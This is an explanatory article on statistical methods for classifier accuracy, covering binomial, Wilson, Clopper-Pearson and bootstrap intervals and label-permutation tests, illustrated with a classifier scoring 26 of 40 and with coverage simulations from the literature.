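# Bootstrap confidence intervals and label-permutation tests for classifier accuracy

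## What a measured accuracy estimates

A classifier is a rule that takes the features of a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the words of an email, and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "junk". Its accuracy is the share of cases it labels correctly. People measure accuracy on a limited number of cases, so they need statistics to draw conclusions about unseen cases. Two methods for doing this make few assumptions and rely mostly on computation. A bootstrap confidence interval puts a range around the measured accuracy. A label-permutation test checks whether the classifier does better than it could if the features carried no information about the labels.

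Most classifiers come from a learning procedure, which turns labelled training cases into a trained classifier and includes any feature selection and tuning of settings. The trained classifier is one fixed rule. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference with two products. A company that makes an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier, builds it into the instrument and wants to make a claim about that classifier's accuracy. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter ships the learning procedure itself, which keeps updating its rules from each user's own mail, so the company has no single classifier to make claims about.

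A classifier's score on its own training cases is a poor guide to either product, because a flexible procedure can fit accidents of those cases that will not recur. So analysts keep back a test set, that is, labelled cases that play no part in training and serve only to measure accuracy. Suppose that a test set holds 40 cases, 20 from each of two classes, and that a trained classifier gets 26 of them right, 13 in each class:

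| | Classifier answers A | Classifier answers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is A | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Label is B | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The measured accuracy is 26/40, or 65%. The balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, is also 65% because the classifier does equally well on both classes.

A score of 26 out of 40, or 65%, is consistent with a wide range of true accuracies. A classifier that is right on 60% of all cases would, by chance, score 26 or more on such a test set about 32% of the time. One that is right on 75% of all cases would score 26 or fewer about 10% of the time. That difference in accuracy would matter to someone choosing between the two classifiers.

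Many studies have too few cases to set aside 40 for testing. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing, but in different rounds. The analyst splits the data into parts, trains on all parts but one, tests on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and pools the results. With 40 cases in ten parts, each round trains a classifier on 36 cases and tests it on the other 4, so every case ends up with one prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. If 26 of these 40 predictions are right, the accuracy is again 65%, but it is now the pooled accuracy of ten classifiers. The classifier that the analyst will probably use in the end, trained on all 40 cases, is not one of them.

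### Three things called accuracy

The true accuracy of a trained classifier *f* is the probability that it correctly labels a new case from the same population:

A(*f*) = P(*f*(X) = Y),

where X stands for the features of the new case and Y for its label. This is the number that the maker of the blood-cell instrument wants. It is fixed once training is over, and a test set estimates it directly.

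The maker of the junk filter wants to know instead how accurate the learning procedure's classifiers are on average. Write D for a training sample of *n* cases and *f*_D for the classifier that the procedure makes from it. A different sample would have given a different classifier with a different true accuracy. The average true accuracy of the procedure at size *n* is E[A(*f*_D)], the mean over all the samples of *n* cases that the population might have supplied. In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in terms of error, between "risk" and "expected risk". They observe that people quite often propose interval methods without formally stating which of the two the interval should capture.

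Cross-validation can estimate the average error over training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model trained on the data set. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show this for linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant size. They prove that, given the features of the training cases, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model trained on those cases. A cross-validation result from another data set, with the same features and freshly drawn outcomes, would therefore estimate that model's error just as well.

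The proof is about squared error in linear regression and does not directly extend to classifiers, though Bates and colleagues cite earlier observations of the same weak link. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the gap between the two quantities is often negligible for an interval, namely when the procedure's error approaches its limit faster than 1/√*n* as the training sample grows. The gap can be substantial for very flexible procedures with many features, such as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote).

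Ten-fold cross-validation on 40 cases trains on 36, so it estimates the average accuracy at *n* = 36. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) takes this as its target, the average performance of a training procedure at the training size used in cross-validation. Applying the result to *n* = 40 requires assuming, as Dietterich points out, that accuracy changes smoothly with the size of the training sample. Nobody can check this assumption directly at the full size. More training data usually improves accuracy, so the estimate tends to be too low.

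Both quantities so far concern the population that supplied the data. Readers often care about a different one, such as patients at another hospital or next year's email. In *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on classifying medical images, a classifier trained to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou reached 97.9% accuracy within that collection. Without retraining, it reached 79.5% on X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 59.4% of the normal images. A skin-cancer classifier trained on images from Vienna fell from 81.7% to 65.2% on images from Barcelona.

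Models vary in how much accuracy they lose on data from a new source, and some lose none. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* describes models trained to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic medication. They were highly accurate within the clinical trial that supplied their training data but no better than chance in other trials. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it compared, but in one of them accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, reports one model whose score for ranking patients (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in an outside group.

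So one cannot assume that accuracy on a new population will be lower, let alone predict by how much. Resampling the Guangzhou X-rays could not have produced the figure of 79.5%, because the accuracy fell due to a difference between those X-rays and others, and the Guangzhou collection contains only one side of that difference. Even a very narrow interval around 97.9% would not have ruled out the drop. Estimating accuracy on a new population requires labelled cases from that population, which form a test set to which the ordinary methods apply.

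### Where the variation comes from

For a single trained classifier, the only random variation that matters comes from which cases are in the test set. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same case, but on 40 other cases from the same population it might have got 23 right, or 29. Wrong labels in the test set are a separate problem. Dietterich notes that if a fixed fraction of the test cases have random wrong labels, no classifier can get its error rate below that fraction.

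For a learning procedure, the training cases vary as well. Dietterich cites decision trees as a serious example of instability, because adding or deleting a few training cases can change the resulting classifier a great deal. According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, random variation in the test cases is usually the largest source of variation for stable methods such as linear regression. Many procedures also use random numbers. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights, so a different random seed gives a different network from the same data. Cross-validation also splits the data at random, and the influence of that split should shrink as the analyst averages over more splits.

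Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources on five deep-learning tasks, from image classification to predicting how peptides bind to a protein. They varied one source at a time over 200 random seeds and held the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variation. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and automatic tuning of settings caused, on average, about as much as the starting weights. Training a network from a few different seeds and reporting the spread therefore leaves out the largest source of variation.

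Each time Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the training set, they tested on the cases left over, so the result reflects changes in the test cases as well as in the training data. On their three classification tasks, the variation was close to what a simple binomial model (a coin with a fixed chance of a right answer, tossed once per test case) predicts from the size of the test set, so the limited number of test cases explained most of the variation.

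### Intervals and tests

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The share it actually achieves is its coverage. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each draw 40 fresh cases, run the same classifier on them and compute a 95% interval. If the method works as intended, about 950 of the intervals will contain the classifier's true accuracy and about 50 will miss it, but no laboratory can tell from its interval alone which group it is in. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage is a property of the method over many uses. It is wrong to say that a single computed interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

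A test starts from a null hypothesis. For classifiers, the most important one is the null of no label information, under which the labels are statistically independent of the features given to the classifier. If this null is true, no rule based on those features can average more than 20 correct out of 40 in the running example, because half the cases carry each label. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, here 26 or more correct. The p-value is not the probability that the null is true.

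Under the null hypothesis that the features carry no information about the label, a classifier's expected accuracy need not be 50%. If nine in ten cases in a population belong to one class, a rule that always predicts that class is right 90% of the time without using the features.

People at every level of training get these definitions wrong. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found persistent misreadings in all groups. Greenland and colleagues also caution that a p-value depends on every assumption used to calculate it, not just the null. If an analyst tried six classifiers on the 40 test cases and reported only the best, the p-value for 26 correct could be small even if none of the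 six had learned anything.

An interval estimates how accurate a classifier is, while a test assesses whether it does better than it would without label information. The two are closely related, since a 95% interval can be built by collecting all the values that a test would not reject at the 5% level. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a classifier can beat guessing without being accurate enough to use. For example, a classifier that is right on 2,120 of 4,000 balanced test cases almost certainly beats guessing, but hardly anyone would want to use it, because its accuracy is only 53%.

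### Two ways of resampling

Computing an interval or a p-value requires knowing how the measured accuracy would vary across new samples, which resampling approximates using the data at hand. The bootstrap imitates drawing new data from the population by drawing cases from the observed data with replacement, as many as there were. Berrar (2024), in *Introduction to the Non-Parametric Bootstrap*, calls the results "samples from a sample". One such sample of the 40 test cases might include one case three times and another not at all. Over many samples, the number correct scatters around 26, and the spread shows how uncertain the measured 65% is. Permutation draws the labels without replacement, which just puts them in a new order. There are still 20 labels of each class, but any link between features and labels is now due to chance. This imitates the null hypothesis that the features carry no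 information about the labels. If the classifier's predictions stay fixed, the number correct now scatters around 20, and this distribution shows how often chance alone would reach 65%.

Permutation tests are older than the bootstrap. Ronald Fisher set out the idea in the 1930s for experiments in which the researcher assigns treatments at random, and E. J. G. Pitman developed it in papers of 1937 and 1938. In such experiments, the random assignment justifies the reshuffling, and the test needs no further assumption. Researchers don't randomly assign classifier labels such as whether a patient has a tumour, so the test must instead assume that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null, reordering them doesn't change the joint distribution of the data. Until computers became cheap in the 1980s, the amount of arithmetic limited such tests to small data sets. *Permutation Tests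 for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure, and reports that computational biologists had already used the method extensively.

Efron introduced the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979) as a more general relative of the jackknife, an older technique that recomputes a statistic with one observation left out at a time. The paper's first worked examples include the variance of a median and the error rates of a linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that separates classes with a straight boundary.

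## Binomial intervals and the binomial test

For one trained classifier and one test set, probability theory gives the distribution of the number of correct answers, so resampling is not strictly necessary. The resulting intervals and tests require only a little arithmetic, and they are the natural standard for judging the bootstrap and the permutation test.

### Why the number correct is binomial

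Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, treats each test case as the toss of a biased coin. The probability of a correct label is the true accuracy A. If K is the number correct among *n* cases, then

P(K = k) = C(n, k) Aᵏ(1 − A)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are the correct ones. This is the binomial distribution. Its standard deviation is √(nA(1 − A)), so a classifier that is right on 65% of all cases will typically land within about three of 26 on a test set of 40.

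The formula requires the learner to commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples, as Langford puts it. An analyst who looks at the score, changes a setting and tests again on the same cases breaks this condition.

The cases must also be independent, which Langford calls the theory's only unverifiable assumption. Langford gives the example of a rule that predicts rain. Neighbouring days have similar weather, so a run of consecutive days contains less information than the same number of independent days, but independence is a reasonable approximation for days that are far apart.

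Finally, every case must have the same probability of a correct answer. Cases can still differ in difficulty if the analyst draws them at random from the population, because each draw then has the same chance of producing a hard one and the probability is A every time. The condition fails slightly when the analyst fixes the class sizes in advance, say at 20 each, and the classifier is more accurate on one class than the other. If it is right on 90% of one class and 40% of the other, its average accuracy is 65%, but the standard deviation of the number correct is 2.6 cases, not the 3.0 that the binomial formula gives. The formula is then a little too conservative. This problem doesn't affect the running example, where the classifier does equally well on both classes.

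### Three intervals for 26 out of 40

The simplest interval relies on the fact that a binomial count is roughly normally distributed when *n* is large. Write p̂ for the measured accuracy k/n, and z for 1.96, the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that enclose 95% of a normal distribution. The Wald interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root estimates the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured accuracy across repeated test sets. For 26 correct out of 40, it is √(0.65 × 0.35/40) = 0.0754. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.148, so the interval runs from 0.502 to 0.798 and just excludes 0.5.

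*A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes the Wald interval as the set of candidate values for the true accuracy that a test would not reject. The test measures how many standard errors lie between p̂ and a candidate value p, and always calculates the standard error from p̂. This is a shortcut, because the standard error depends on the true accuracy. With 40 test examples and a true accuracy of 50%, it would be √(0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.0791, not the 0.0754 calculated from p̂.

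Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids the shortcut by calculating the standard error afresh for each candidate. It contains every p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 26 out of 40, the Wilson interval is (0.698 ± 0.155)/1.096, or 0.495 to 0.779, which includes one half. The Wald interval excludes one half because 65% is 1.99 standard errors above 50% when using Wald's standard error, just over the cut-off of 1.96, compared with 1.90 when using Wilson's.

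The Wilson interval is centred on 63.7% rather than the observed 65% because the formula pulls the estimate towards one half, much as if the analyst had added two correct and two wrong answers to the data. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes Agresti and Coull's simpler interval, which adds these four answers and then applies the Wald formula. With 28 correct out of 44, it runs from 49.4% to 77.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

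The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself and no normal approximation. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which 26 or more correct would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which 26 or fewer would have that probability:

P(K ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower limit, and P(K ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper limit.

Software computes both limits as quantiles of beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). For 26 out of 40, the limits are 0.483 and 0.794.

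These three intervals differ by at most two percentage points at either end, which would rarely change a decision unless it depended heavily on the 50% line. They differ much more when accuracy is high. In a tutorial on intervals for classifiers, Raschka tested a decision tree on measurements of 23 iris flowers. It classified 22 correctly, and the Wald interval ran from 87.3% to 104.0%. Raschka cut the interval off at 100%, but that corrects only the upper end. With a perfect score, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the Wald interval has no width. For that reason, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for success rates measured on a few runs.

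| 95% interval | 26 of 40 | 22 of 23 | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 50.2% to 79.8% | 87.3% to 104.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49.5% to 77.9% | 79.0% to 99.2% | 91.2% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 48.3% to 79.4% | 78.1% to 99.9% | 91.2% to 100% |

Statisticians disagree about whether to use the Clopper-Pearson interval or Wilson's. Langford wants exact binomial calculations to become standard in machine learning because a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy. Brown and colleagues call the same interval "wastefully conservative", since its coverage is often above 95% and it is wider than necessary. For 40 cases or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian one that gives similar results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also prefer Wilson's to Clopper-Pearson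 for testing language models on small benchmarks, and point out that SciPy, a free Python library, computes both.

Wilson's interval is good enough for most reports. Its coverage is close to 95% on average, though it can fall below that for particular true accuracies. A manufacturer that must guarantee a minimum accuracy has a reason to accept the wider Clopper-Pearson interval. There is no reason to prefer the Wald interval in either case.

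### Textbook formulas in small samples

Martin and Hirschberg (1996), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates II*, examined how well the textbook methods suited machine learning, where test sets then usually had 200 cases or fewer. They concluded that the Wald interval is a poor approximation for small samples or low error rates. A continuity correction, which widens the interval by half a case at each end because counts are whole numbers, does not fix this.

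They found that the accuracy of the normal approximation depends mainly on the number of errors, not the size of the test set. The binomial distribution is symmetric when about half the answers are wrong and becomes more skewed as errors become rarer, while the normal distribution is always symmetric. In their example, a classifier is wrong on 1% of cases and the test set has 396 cases, so the expected number of errors is about four. The normal approximation then assigns a probability of about 1 in 40 to a negative number of errors.

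Textbooks give different rules for when the approximation is safe. Martin and Hirschberg cite one that requires at least five expected errors and five expected correct answers. A stricter rule requires n × A × (1 − A) to be at least 10. A measured accuracy of 26 out of 40 easily passes the first rule but narrowly fails the second, with a product of 9.1. The rules also depend on the true accuracy, which is unknown. Even meeting the stricter rule does not guarantee a good approximation. Brown and colleagues found that with 40 cases and a true accuracy of 50%, where the product is exactly 10, the Wald interval's coverage is 91.9%.

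When a classifier makes fewer than 10 errors, Martin and Hirschberg recommend limits from a beta distribution. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate is before testing, and updates it with the test results. They use the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when nothing specific is known about the problem. With *m* errors in *n* cases, the updated distribution is Beta(m + 0.5, n − m + 0.5), and the interval is its central 95%. They supply an approximate formula for people without suitable software. Applied to the 14 errors in the running example, it gives an accuracy between 49.7% and 78.4%.

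They also compared the textbook interval with an "alternative" formula, which is Wilson's interval. Wilson's limits always stay between 0 and 100%. They warn, though, that an interval can stay within this range and still be inaccurate. Because the methods differ so much in small samples, they consider a reported interval to be of little use unless its method is stated.

The textbook formulas did better as significance tests. For two classifiers tested on separate sets of cases, Martin and Hirschberg compared the normal approximation with an exact binomial calculation for every possible pair of error counts. At the 5% level, the two methods led to the same decision in 94% of pairs with 10 cases per classifier and in 97% with 100. In most of the remaining pairs, the difference was significant under the approximation but not under the exact calculation. Martin and Hirschberg also warn against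 replacing the test with a popular check, whether one classifier's score lies outside the other's confidence interval, because this ignores the uncertainty in the first score.

### Testing against one half

The binomial test uses the same distribution but sets the accuracy to its value under the null hypothesis that the data carry no information about the labels. This value is 50% when the two classes are equally common. *NIMH's MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides on decoding brain activity, compares this null to tossing a fair coin and recommends the test for accuracies obtained without cross-validation.

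The one-sided p-value is the probability of 26 or more heads in 40 tosses. Adding up the binomial probabilities from 26 to 40 gives

P(K ≥ 26) = 0.040.

For 25 or more correct, the sum is 0.077. The smallest count that is significant at the 5% level is therefore 26, which the running example only just reaches. *Better than random?* (Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues, 2008) gives the same count as the upper limit of a chance result for 20 trials per class. Because the number correct must be a whole number, no cut-off has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, and a cut-off of 26 has a rate of 4.0%. The test is also easy to fail, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 65% would score 26 or more on only 57% of such test sets.

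The test rejects 50%, but the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both contain it, because the test is one-sided and the intervals are two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. The p-value of 0.040 is below 5% but above 2.5%. A two-sided test would double it to 0.081 and would not reject 50% either. It would take 27 correct answers, with a one-sided p-value of 0.019, for the test to reject 50% and both intervals to exclude it.

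The interval that matches the one-sided test puts the whole 5% at the lower end. The Clopper-Pearson version runs from 50.8% to 100%, so it excludes 50%, which the test also rejects. The Wald interval excludes 50% too, but only because its standard error is too small.

This apparent conflict can appear in ordinary software output. According to its *R Documentation* page, the widely used `confusionMatrix` function in the R package caret reports a 95% interval for accuracy and a one-sided test. The interval is a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, so for the running example the function would print 48.3% to 79.4% next to a p-value of 0.040.

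A one-sided test is appropriate for checking whether a classifier beats guessing, because a score well below 50% would not count as success. The analyst should choose it before seeing the result. The analyst needs a two-sided test if they would also have reported a low score, such as 14 out of 40, as a discovery, perhaps because it suggested that two labels had been swapped.

### When one class is larger

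Now suppose that the 40 test cases include 30 from one class and 10 from the other. A rule that always names the larger class scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. A binomial test against 50% gives

P(K ≥ 30) = 0.001.

The arithmetic is correct, and the rule's accuracy in such a population is above 50%. But the rule does not distinguish between the classes, so 50% was the wrong value to test.

The usual remedy is to test against the share of the largest class, which caret calls the "no information rate". Against 75%, the p-value for 30 correct is 0.58. A classifier would need at least 35 correct, or 87.5%, to be significant at the 5% level. *Debian's confusionMatrix.Rd*, a copy of the source file for caret's manual page, has an example with the same class proportions but more cases, 86 normal and 258 abnormal. The classifier gets 285 of the 344 right, or 82.8%. That is below 87.5%, but with so many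 cases the p-value against 75% is about 0.0003.

Caret uses the largest class's share of the test data as the baseline, which can make the test too strict. If two classes are equally common in the population but a random test set of 40 cases contains 22 of one and 18 of the other, the baseline is 55% instead of 50%. The p-value for 26 correct then rises from 0.040 to 0.13, although always guessing the larger class would be right only half the time on new cases. When the population share is known, it is the better baseline.

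Even with the correct share for the larger class, the null hypothesis is now that the classifier's accuracy is no higher than that of always predicting that class. Rejecting it is good evidence that the classifier uses label information, because no rule without such information can have a higher true accuracy. Failing to reject it is much weaker evidence that the classifier has learned nothing.

A classifier might get 21 of the 30 cases in the larger class right and 8 of the 10 in the smaller. Its accuracy is 29/40, or 72.5%, which is below 75%, so the test cannot reject. Yet it predicts the smaller class for 80% of the cases that belong to it and only 30% of the others. A rule that predicted each class as often as this classifier does, but ignored the features, would be right on about 54% of cases. The classifier falls short of 75% because it predicts the smaller class more often than a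 rule designed to maximise only accuracy would.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) considers accuracy inappropriate for unbalanced classes and recommends separate measures such as recall, the share of one class's cases that the classifier identifies. The binomial formulas still apply to recall if *n* is the number of cases in that class. The rule that always predicts the larger class identifies none of the 10 cases in the smaller one, with a Wilson interval from 0% to 28%. The classifier with 72.5% accuracy identifies 8 of the 10, with an interval from 49% to 94%. Both intervals are wide because recall for the smaller class uses only 10 cases, however large the other class is. Balanced accuracy averages the recall of the two classes, so it is not a single binomial proportion and needs a different method.

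## Bootstrapping the test set of a trained classifier

The bootstrap requires no formula for how a metric varies between test sets, so the same procedure works for balanced accuracy and plain accuracy. Resampling only the test set keeps the classifier fixed, so the interval describes that classifier and not the learning procedure that produced it.

### The procedure

For the classifier that is right on 26 of 40 cases, the steps are:

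1. Run the classifier once on the 40 test cases and record each case's true label and prediction.
2. Pick one of the 40 cases at random, write it down and put it back. Do this 40 times to get one bootstrap sample.
3. Calculate the accuracy on the bootstrap sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 accuracies and read an interval from them.

Each case keeps its label and prediction in a bootstrap sample, so a case that the classifier got right counts as right every time it is drawn. Drawing cases individually assumes that they are independent. If several cases come from one patient, the analyst should instead draw patients and include all of each patient's cases.

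Berrar cites a common recommendation of 1,000 repetitions for a rough answer and at least 10,000 for a more accurate one. More repetitions make the simulation more precise, but they add no information about the classifier and don't make the interval narrower. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 repetitions on test sets as small as 45 questions, and points out that the sample size is still 45.

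### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

Several methods turn the 10,000 bootstrap values into an interval. Let θ be the true value of the metric, θ̂ the value measured on the real test set, and θ* a value from a bootstrap sample. Let L and U be the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the bootstrap values, so the middle 95% lie between them.

The percentile interval is simply

[L, U].

In the running example, L is 20 correct out of 40 and U is 32, so the interval runs from 50% to 80%. The number correct is always a whole number, so the limits can only change in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and this interval actually contains about 97% of the bootstrap accuracies.

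The basic interval, also called the reverse percentile interval, starts from the error of the measurement. Nobody knows θ̂ − θ, the amount by which the measured accuracy misses the true one. But the analyst can see θ* − θ̂, the amount by which each bootstrap accuracy misses the measured one. If the two errors have the same distribution, θ̂ − θ lies between L − θ̂ and U − θ̂ in 95% of samples. Solving for θ gives

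[2θ̂ − U, 2θ̂ − L].

This is the percentile interval reflected around the measured value. For 26 out of 40, the limits are 1.30 − 0.80 and 1.30 − 0.50. These are again 50% and 80% because L and U happen to be equally far from 65%.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, uses bootstrap values too but adjusts which quantiles to read. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The BCa interval runs from the α₁ quantile of the bootstrap values to the α₂ quantile, where

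α₁ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

α₂ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96))).

If z₀ and *a* are both zero, these are 2.5% and 97.5%, and the result is the percentile interval.

The bias correction z₀ is Φ⁻¹ of the share of bootstrap values that lie below θ̂. It is zero when half of them do. The acceleration *a* reflects how the standard error changes as the true value changes. To calculate it, the analyst leaves out one case at a time and recomputes the metric, which gives *n* values θ̂₍ᵢ₎ with mean θ̄. Then

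a = Σ(θ̄ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎)³ / (6[Σ(θ̄ − θ̂₍ᵢ₎)²]^(3/2)).

For accuracy, this simplifies to (1 − 2p̂)/(6√(np̂(1 − p̂))), where p̂ is the measured accuracy. It equals −0.017 for 26 correct out of 40. It is negative for any accuracy above 50%, and a negative value moves both limits of the interval down.

Ties complicate z₀, which depends on the share of bootstrap samples with accuracy below the observed value. About 43% of the samples have fewer than 26 correct answers, and another 13% have exactly 26. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, write the formula so that ties count as below, which gives an interval from 52.5% to 80% for 26 out of 40. If ties do not count, the interval runs from 47.5% to 77.5%. The treatment of ties, which few users would think to check, therefore decides whether the interval contains 50%. Counting half of the ties is a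 reasonable compromise and gives 50% to 77.5%, although the upper limit is so close to a boundary that some simulations would return 80%.

### The bootstrap count is binomial

A test set of 40 cases has C(79, 40), or about 5 × 10²², distinct bootstrap samples, but only 41 possible scores, from 0 to 40 correct. A short argument gives the probability of each score.

Every draw picks one of the 40 cases with equal probability. The classifier was right on 26 of them, so the draw yields a correct answer with probability 26/40. The cases go back after each draw, so the 40 draws are independent. The number correct in a bootstrap sample, K*, is therefore the number of heads in 40 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time:

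P(K* = k) = C(40, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35⁴⁰⁻ᵏ.

For any test set of *n* cases with measured accuracy p̂, the number of correct predictions in a bootstrap sample has exactly a binomial distribution with *n* trials and success probability p̂. For plain accuracy, the 10,000 repetitions therefore only approximate a distribution that statistical software can compute directly. The standard deviation of the bootstrap accuracies is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), the same as the standard error in the Wald interval, and equals 0.075 in the running example.

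*When Cases Get Rare* (2026), which tests language models on 639 clinical questions, reports 56.0% accuracy for GPT-5.2, with a bootstrap interval from 52.27% to 59.94% based on 1,000 repetitions. The Wald formula gives nearly the same interval, 52.2% to 59.9%. Its width, almost eight percentage points, shows how uncertain the accuracy is. The mean of the binomial distribution of bootstrap accuracies is always the measured accuracy, so the average over the repetitions would be close to it even on a benchmark of 10 questions. The paper nevertheless takes the closeness of that average, 55.97%, to the measured accuracy as a sign that the benchmark gives stable results.

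Because of this identity, bootstrap intervals for accuracy can be expected to fail in much the same places as Wald intervals. The number of correct predictions is binomial, with the unknown true accuracy as its success probability. The bootstrap and the Wald interval both substitute the measured accuracy for the true one, whereas Wilson's interval does not.

### High and perfect scores

The three bootstrap intervals are nearly identical at 65% accuracy but differ more as accuracy rises. The table compares them with Wilson's interval. The BCa bias correction counts half of the ties between bootstrap and observed accuracy.

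| 95% interval | 26 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 50.0% to 80.0% | 87.5% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Basic | 50.0% to 80.0% | 90.0% to 102.5% | 100% to 100% |
| BCa | 50.0% to 77.5% | 82.5% to 100% | undefined |
| Wilson | 49.5% to 77.9% | 83.5% to 98.6% | 91.2% to 100% |

When a classifier gets 38 of 40 test cases right, the bootstrap accuracies spread further below the observed 95% than above it, because they cannot exceed 100%. The basic method reflects them around 95%, so its interval extends further above 95% than below it and passes 100%. Wilson's interval extends much further down than up, and BCa also moves its lower limit down.

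When all 40 answers are right, every bootstrap sample has an accuracy of 100%, so the percentile and basic intervals both shrink to a single point. The BCa interval cannot be computed, because leaving out any one case still gives 100% and the acceleration becomes zero divided by zero. But a perfect score does not prove that the classifier never errs, since one with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 40 right on about 13% of such test sets. The Wilson interval allows for this, with a lower limit of 91.2%.

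Perfect scores on small benchmarks are common enough to matter. Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for language models on the 15 questions of AIME II 2025, a mathematics competition, and some of the bootstrap intervals had zero width.

Anglin proposes a repair that works like the Agresti-Coull interval, adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the data before resampling. A score of 40 out of 40 becomes 41 out of 42, and the percentile interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. Anglin tested it on simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases with true values from 50% to 95%. It improved on the ordinary percentile bootstrap, which was among the least accurate methods, as was the Wald interval. For plain accuracy, the Wilson interval is simpler and needs no imaginary data, but the repair is useful for metrics that Wilson's formula does not cover.

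### Coverage in simulations

Measuring the coverage of an interval method requires knowing the true accuracy, so researchers use simulated data. André and colleagues based their simulations on 19 trained models and 12 medical image classification tasks, including eye photographs, skin lesions and X-rays. For each of the 228 combinations of model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs on the real test images and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 250 cases, and calculated intervals for every sample, using 9,999 repetitions for each bootstrap interval.

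With 10 cases, the median coverage for accuracy was close to 95% for Wilson's interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa. The differences were statistically detectable at every sample size, but André and colleagues consider them meaningful only below 25 cases. The basic bootstrap usually had the worst coverage of the three bootstrap methods, and the Wald interval also did poorly. The Clopper-Pearson interval covered the true value more often than necessary.

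Ten cases are too few despite the good coverage, because the median interval at that size was about 50 percentage points wide. André and colleagues found that classification typically needs about 250 cases for an interval 10 points wide. The binomial formula explains this figure, since an interval of that width requires about 1,537 × p̂(1 − p̂) cases, which is roughly 250 at 80% accuracy. At the running example's 65% accuracy, it would require 350.

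Medians can hide severe failures. André and colleagues looked for combinations with unusually low coverage when the percentile bootstrap used 50 cases. They found 15 for accuracy, all in data sets with unequal class sizes. The worst were in a skin-lesion data set with 98% of its images in one class, where the intervals for seven models with 98% accuracy had coverage of only 57% to 69%.

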